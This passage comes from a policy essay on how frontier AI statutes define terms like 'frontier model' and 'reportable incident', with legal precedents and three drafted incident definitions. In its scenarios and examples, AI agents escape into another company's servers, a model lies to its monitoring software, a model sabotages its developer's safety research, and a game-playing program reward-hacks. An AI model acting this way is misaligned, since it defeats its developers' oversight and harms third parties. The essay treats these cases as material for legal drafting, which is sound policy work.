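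In later work, Edelman argued that courts come to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, so the regulated organizations end up shaping the law. She and four colleagues tested this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using about a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges mentioned an employer's structures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them. Deferring meant inferring fair treatment without properly examining whether the structures worked. Deference became more common over the period. However, written opinions leave out most cases that settle, and judges may have had better reason to trust employers' structures by 1999 than in 1965.

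A visible structure can also change outcomes. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Structures that made particular people responsible for diversity, such as committees and dedicated staff, led to the broadest gains in the share of managers who were women or Black. Diversity training had much less effect. By analogy, a safety committee with the authority to delay a model might matter more than a well-written policy.

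SB 53 has all three features that Edelman identified, but it requires the framework itself, whereas the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination. A judge who accepted an office as proof of compliance with the Civil Rights Act was therefore confusing a means with the end. A judge who found that a developer had complied with SB 53 because it had published and followed an adequate framework would be applying the law correctly, even if the framework did little for safety. Edelman's theory applies more directly to laws that require "reasonable care", because a court might infer care from the existence of a framework.

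### Experiments on vague and precise rules

Vague wording may also affect how hard people try to comply, since it could let them conclude that whatever suits them is legal. *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms* (Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel, 2008) uses experiments to study how unclear law interacts with people's interests and their beliefs about what others do.

In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (2009), Feldman and Doron Teichman tested how unclear law affects people's willingness to comply. Several hundred students in Israel and the United States read about hypothetical situations in which a penalty was uncertain, either because the law was unclear or because the law was clear but enforcement was unreliable. The students were less willing to comply when the law was unclear, even though the expected penalty was the same.

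In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance* (2018), Constantine Boussalis, Feldman and Henry Smith asked participants to edit a document after reading either general or detailed instructions. They also varied whether the instructions referred to good faith and to monitoring, and measured editing quality separately from compliance. They had expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to improve compliance but harm performance. They mainly found that detailed instructions led to better performance than vague ones, at least in a task like editing, where people need guidance.

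These results only partly apply to AI companies. A developer usually knows more about its models than the legislature does, so it would learn less from detailed instructions than the editors did. Its lawyers can also look for a favorable reading more systematically than a student would, but the developer has a reputation to protect and employees who may object.

Accounting is a closer comparison because it involves companies with money at stake. In a 2002 study, Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley asked 253 auditors at one large firm about clients who seemed to be manipulating their reported earnings, and collected 515 examples. Managers were more likely to arrange transactions to fit a standard's wording when the standard was precise, and to rely on convenient judgments when it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to demand corrections when managers matched their method to the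 standard in this way. The examples depend on the auditors' memories and suspicions, but they suggest that precision changes how companies get around a rule and may not stop them from trying. An AI developer could similarly stop training just below a compute threshold, or decide that a risk is not "material".

### How developers write and read their frameworks

Developers' frameworks leave many important terms open. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52 percent. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or to specify a capability level at which they would pause development.

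The study appeared just before SB 53's duties began, so it can't show how companies responded to them. A low score may also reflect criteria that suit nuclear plants better than AI. Still, the study shows that when companies were free to choose their words, they rarely committed to a number an outsider could check.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own legally binding framework required for models with high cyber capability, according to Fortune. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the same wording was clear.

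If a court had to decide such a case, it could borrow a rule from contract law and resolve the ambiguity against the party that wrote the text. That would give developers a reason to write more clearly. But a framework is not a contract, and when a law imposes penalties, courts often interpret it in the defendant's favor, which would reward the developer for vague drafting.

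## How drafters can keep definitions from drifting

Courts, auditors and companies decide what a vague term means after a law has passed. Legislators can leave them less to decide by choosing words more carefully, but even a carefully worded definition can stop serving its purpose a few years later without any change to its text.

*The governance misspecification problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, takes its name from machine learning. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, because points were easier to measure than winning. The program learned to drive in circles, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats, and never finished the race. In governance misspecification, the legal equivalent, a rule relies on a proxy, and following the proxy no longer achieves what the legislators wanted. The rule may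 be *overinclusive*, covering cases its purpose doesn't require, or *underinclusive*, missing cases its purpose does require. A little of both is often worth accepting to get a rule that is easy to follow and enforce.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed more completely. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become a standard household appliance. The act let people copy music at home but charged a royalty on machines that made digital copies. Its definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on an object that also holds computer programs, so it excluded music on every hard drive. When a company began selling the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied songs from a computer, the record industry sued and lost. The Ninth Circuit conceded that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any device could escape the royalty by passing the music through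 a computer first, but it found the text clear. The definition had become useless within seven years, though not because it was vague.

### Choosing the words

A drafter can state the law's purpose beside the definition, as Congress did in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019. This helps judges decide borderline cases and reminds agencies that the proxy is not the goal. The clause is stronger if it instructs courts to read every provision to serve that purpose, because even judges who dislike arguments from purpose must follow instructions in the text. But a purpose clause rarely fixes wording that is clear and wrong. The Hugging Face hack wasn't reportable under SB 53, even though the law's findings call for informing the authorities of emerging risks. Purposes can also conflict. The same findings, in the text that AGORA reproduces, promise to alert the public to serious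 risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", so each side in a lawsuit could quote the half of the sentence that supports its case. According to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work.

Joining alternative triggers with "or" protects a law against the failure of any one proxy. The EU's AI Act does this by letting the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold. If the home recording law had also covered any device whose main use was copying music, it would probably have covered the Rio.

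When a definition lists alternatives, one of them may cover something nobody had in mind. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans distributing any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed mainly to break the encryption on copyrighted works. Representative Howard Coble, one of its architects, said the drafters were aiming at "black boxes", physical gadgets with almost no lawful use. Those gadgets never appeared, because pirates shared free software instead. Courts applied the ban to the software, and even to links to websites that offered it, which raised questions about free speech that Congress had not considered. The Institute for Law & AI's paper treats this as misspecification, but someone concerned mainly with piracy could reply that the long list worked, since it covered the tool pirates used.

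Pairing a numerical threshold with a rebuttable presumption, as the AI Act does at 10^25 operations, gives most companies a quick answer and lets the unusual ones argue for an exemption. This works best when there are few unusual ones. If most models above the threshold come to deserve an exemption, as the forecast described earlier suggests, raising the threshold would be less work for everyone. The presumption also corrects only overinclusion, so the AI Act needs designation as well to cover dangerous models below the threshold.

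Drafters can prevent some disputes by specifying who assesses a condition and as of what date. SB 1047's final text measured training cost at the average market price of cloud computing "at the start of training as reasonably assessed by the developer". A run that would cost $104 million at January's prices might cost $96 million at June's, and without a fixed date the developer could argue that the law stopped covering its model partway through training. AB 853's "technically feasible" lacks such a date. Developers are the natural choice to assess facts in their own records, such as cost, but a poor choice to judge matters such as whether a risk is material.

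In 2011, Nevada's legislature passed the first American law on self-driving cars. The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates" to drive itself without a human operator's active intervention. Commentators soon noticed that this technically included new cars that could brake by themselves to avoid a collision, and the legislature had to repeal the definition and write a more detailed one. The drafters would probably have found the problem quickly if they had tried to list three vehicles that met the definition and three that did not.

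Examples become outdated, however, and lawyers draw conclusions from what a list omits. Readers can also easily overlook examples that are in the wrong place. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 does not count "loss of value of equity" as damage to property. A court would therefore very probably reject the argument, considered earlier, that a fall in a company's share price could count as a billion-dollar catastrophe. But the exclusion isn't in the act's list of definitions, where a reader would look for it.

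Sometimes it is best to leave a term undefined. The Sherman Act of 1890, the basis of American antitrust law, bans contracts "in restraint of trade" without defining the phrase. Taken literally, it would ban almost every contract, since a promise to sell to one buyer restrains a sale to another. In 1911 the Supreme Court supplied the missing qualifier by reading the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. Courts have had a steady supply of antitrust cases since then, but they are unlikely to have one for frontier AI laws. The federal computer crime statute shows the risk of leaving a term undefined. It bans accessing a computer "without authorization" but doesn't define authorization, and prosecutors charged people who had merely broken a website's terms of service before courts narrowed the phrase.

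A law can also regulate how a system is used without defining the technology. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, compares the OECD's definition of an AI system with the one in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2019. The OECD had to revise its definition after ChatGPT appeared, because it described what such systems can do. The bill covered any automated system used for important decisions about people, and its definition needed no update. Frontier AI laws can't easily define systems by their use, since they are meant to apply before anyone has put the model to use.

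The handbook also found that drafters often copy a definition into a law with a different goal and leave out a companion term that had limited it. A state that copied SB 53's definition of "frontier model" but not its definition of "large frontier developer" could impose the heaviest duties on a two-person company that fine-tunes someone else's model.

### Letting an agency update the definition

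Any definition eventually goes out of date, so many drafters give an agency the power to revise it, which can be quick. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to stay within the limits and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. In October 2023 the department extended the rule to those chips, waived the usual 30-day wait and put the change into effect within a week. The secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the limits again, she would control it "the very next day".

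The power to update a definition should let an agency replace the measure as well as change the threshold. In the 1990s the government used its power to raise the threshold for exporting supercomputers. But by the end of the decade, engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold for a single machine would have helped. The government kept the old measure until 2006 anyway. SB 1047 would have left California with the same problem, because its agency could have changed the compute threshold but not replaced compute with another measure. Executive Order 14110 was more flexible, since it let the Commerce Department choose the "set of technical conditions".

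A statute can also define a term by reference to an outside standard. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a federal agency's rule must name a particular version of the standard, but Congress can adopt future versions in advance. For example, Congress defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, which experts keep revising. It could similarly define a dangerous capability by the current edition of a testing standard, if a good one existed. The committee that wrote the standard would then be writing part of the law, and AI companies would want seats on it.

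Three doctrines limit what American federal agencies can do with a definition. One is the end of *Chevron* deference, described earlier. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, so Cavello and Garcia overstate the effect of this change when they conclude in their handbook that legislators "can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies".

The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first invoked by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great "economic or political significance". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets the Commerce Department set the technical conditions that define a frontier model. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a newly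 invented kind of system that needs little compute. A skeptical court could hold that Congress had never clearly approved the expansion, even though the statute required the department to keep its conditions up to date.

The non-delegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its power to legislate, but in practice Congress only has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Gorsuch argued in 2019 for a stricter test that would limit agencies to "filling up the details", but the Court kept the lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

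Under these doctrines, an agency that can adjust only the compute threshold is safe in court but can't respond when compute stops mattering. Letting the agency define "frontier model" however it likes would allow it to respond to any change, but would leave it more exposed to a legal challenge. A sensible middle course would be for Congress to state the purpose, list the factors the agency may use, such as compute, tested capabilities and number of users, and expressly allow the agency to replace one factor with another.

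### Delegated acts and annual reviews

The European Union and California have different ways of updating a threshold, and neither is subject to the American federal doctrines. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 figure, or add benchmarks and indicators, to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, so the old definition stays unless the legislature acts.

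California's yearly reviews have no end date, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires the department to consider similar thresholds elsewhere and to consult academics, companies and others. The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. These preferences favor compute and revenue over any test of capability, so the department could follow its instructions and still recommend a neater version of a proxy that no longer tracks danger. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as California's purposes allow. If the FRONTIER Act passed, its definition would therefore probably shape California's.

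The European method is stronger in principle, but the Commission's hesitation over its threshold shows that a regulator with the power to update a threshold may not use it. Mandatory reviews also have a poor record in the United States, where agencies often treat them as a formality, though *The governance misspecification problem* notes that they often work well in other countries. One remedy would be to make a threshold expire unless the responsible body renews it and gives reasons. This would force a decision, but a deadlocked legislature could let the whole duty lapse.

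### Regulating developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large companies instead of particular models, which would avoid most of these problems. Its sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would apply to the developer's risky activities as a whole. Banks and insurers already face rules of this kind, because their products change too fast for regulators to approve one at a time.

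Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that training compute is becoming harder to count. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, should the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computation used to run it count as training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, should a small model built on that design be covered too? They concede that each question has an answer, but a legislature would have to choose one, and 50 states might choose differently.

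Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangers don't come from a model's properties. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A law that regulates companies also doesn't need to define what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" model, which invites argument about how much modification is substantial. Under their scheme, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on major capabilities it had found in any of its models.

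Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a developer could split its spending among several companies so that none reaches $1 billion. Courts and regulators have long experience with this trick, and SB 53 already adds up the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models from small developers, which the threshold would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this, and argue only that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks and need their own rules.

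The sample text also shifts some of the vagueness to the question of which spending counts. It counts spending on models trained on "extensive, diverse datasets" with the "express or foreseeable aim" of reasoning at least as well as a typical person. A company that spent $1.2 billion on AI could argue that $300 million of it went to narrower systems and that the law doesn't apply. But Ball and Ramakrishnan think that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, and if most of them spend far more than the threshold, few will be able to make that argument. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already combine a compute test for the model with a financial test for the company, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept that combination as a step toward their approach.

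### Defining models by what they can do

The Center for Data Innovation proposes keeping the focus on models but having a federal agency define them by dangerous capabilities instead of compute. The center cites the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models as a precedent, and hopes a single federal definition would keep the states' definitions from diverging.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) observe that the capabilities of general-purpose systems are hard to evaluate reliably because the systems have no specific task. Testers can check a tumor-detection program against scans with known answers. But a general model's score on one set of biology questions is much weaker evidence of how it would help a determined person over several weeks.

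The definition could also discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties trigger the law, developers have a reason not to look for them. Suppose two companies train similar models. One spends $3 million on thorough tests, finds that its model can help with pathogens, and becomes subject to the law. The other runs no tests and can truthfully say that it doesn't know of any such ability.

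A drafter could reduce this problem by using both measures. Any model above a fairly low compute threshold would have to undergo specified tests, and only those that scored high enough would face the heavier duties. A mistake in the compute threshold would then matter less, because crossing it would only require a developer to have the model tested, not to run a full safety program. However, models below the threshold would still be exempt, and Congress would have to state clearly who may set the tests, for the reasons given above.

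### One definition in three versions

The reportable incident is a good term on which to try these methods, because SB 53's definition misses events that most people would want the authorities to hear about. The three versions below are illustrations, not proposals from any legislature. Each has to deal with five cases:

- **Stolen weights.** An intruder copies a frontier model's weights. Nobody has been hurt, and nobody knows who has the copy.
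- **Agents in a third party's systems.** During an evaluation, a developer's agents get out and read files on another company's servers.
- **A planned test.** A developer sets out to discover whether a model will lie to the software that monitors it. The model lies, inside a sealed environment.
- **A minor outage.** A server fault interrupts the monitoring of a model for ten minutes. The logs later show that it did nothing unusual.
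- **Mass casualties.** A customer uses a released model's advice to make a pathogen, and 60 people die. The developer never lost control of the model.

The first, second and fifth seem worth reporting. The other two would mostly waste the state's time.

Version 1, an illustration, defines a reportable incident by its outcome: "A reportable incident is an event in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of at least one person."

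Version 2 (an illustration) defines incidents by listing events: "A reportable incident is any of the following, whether or not it harms anyone: (a) someone obtains a frontier model's weights without the developer's permission; (b) a frontier model enters a computer system without the owner's permission; (c) a frontier model deceives its developer; or (d) the developer loses the ability to monitor or stop a frontier model."

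*Version 3, combined (illustration).* "A reportable incident is (a) a death or serious injury to which a frontier model materially contributes; (b) the taking of a frontier model's weights, or a frontier model's entry into a computer system, without the owner's permission; or (c) any other event that would lead a reasonable developer to think such harm more likely than it stated in its latest risk assessment. Paragraph (c) does not include (i) behavior that a written test plan was designed to provoke, if its effects stayed inside the test environment; or (ii) a loss of monitoring that lasted less than an hour, if the model did nothing outside its instructions during that time. The developer must decide whether an event is reportable within 72 hours of learning of it and keep its reasons for the state to inspect."

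| Case | Worth reporting? | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Yes | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Agents in a third party's systems | Yes | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Planned test | No | Left out | Covered | Left out |
| Minor outage | No | Left out | Covered | Left out |
| Mass casualties | Yes | Covered | Missed | Covered |

Version 1 is short and hard to dispute, but it excludes every near miss. California moved in this direction in 2025, when late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", in the words of a California Legislature analysis. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a rule defined by its outcome can't apply until the damage is done. That objection is decisive for the post's subject, a ban on AI that could cause human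 extinction. It is weaker against a reporting duty, since a report after the first death may prevent a second. Version 1 also has a drawback that doesn't show up in the five cases. If a doctor relies on a chatbot's wrong answer and seriously injures a patient, the developer may have to file a report. Raising the minimum to ten victims would avoid that but would exclude an attack that killed nine.

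Version 2 follows the post's advice to define the precursors of a disaster, as arms control does with quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It would produce far too many reports. If a developer ran 2,000 deception tests a month and the model was deceptive in 5 percent of them, paragraph (c) would require 100 reports a month, and six such developers would send the state 7,200 a year. It would also miss the mass-casualty event, because a customer who simply asks for help triggers none of the listed events.

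Precise definitions of precursors also make evasion easier. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it did not count as being in orbit. Similarly, if an AI agent tricked another company's employee into sending it files, its developer could argue that the agent had never entered that company's systems.

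Version 3 gets all five cases right, but it is several times as long and adds conditions that a company can exploit. A developer could write a test plan broad enough to cover "any unsafe behavior", and then no deception during an evaluation would count under paragraph (c). The drafter could require the plan to name the specific behavior, but that would add another qualifier. A developer whose last risk assessment found high risk would also have less to report than one whose assessment found low risk, and the 72 hours would start later for a developer that seldom read its logs.

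Most of these problems come from paragraph (c) and its exceptions. Without them, Version 3 would be a single short sentence and would still give the right result in all five cases. Paragraph (c) is meant to cover events that nobody thought to list. For example, only paragraph (c) would cover a model that quietly sabotaged its own developer's safety research without injuring anyone, stealing weights or entering an outside system. A legislature that trusted its list could leave the paragraph out, but the Hugging Face hack fell outside SB 53's list only about six months after the law took effect, which is a fairly strong reason to keep it.
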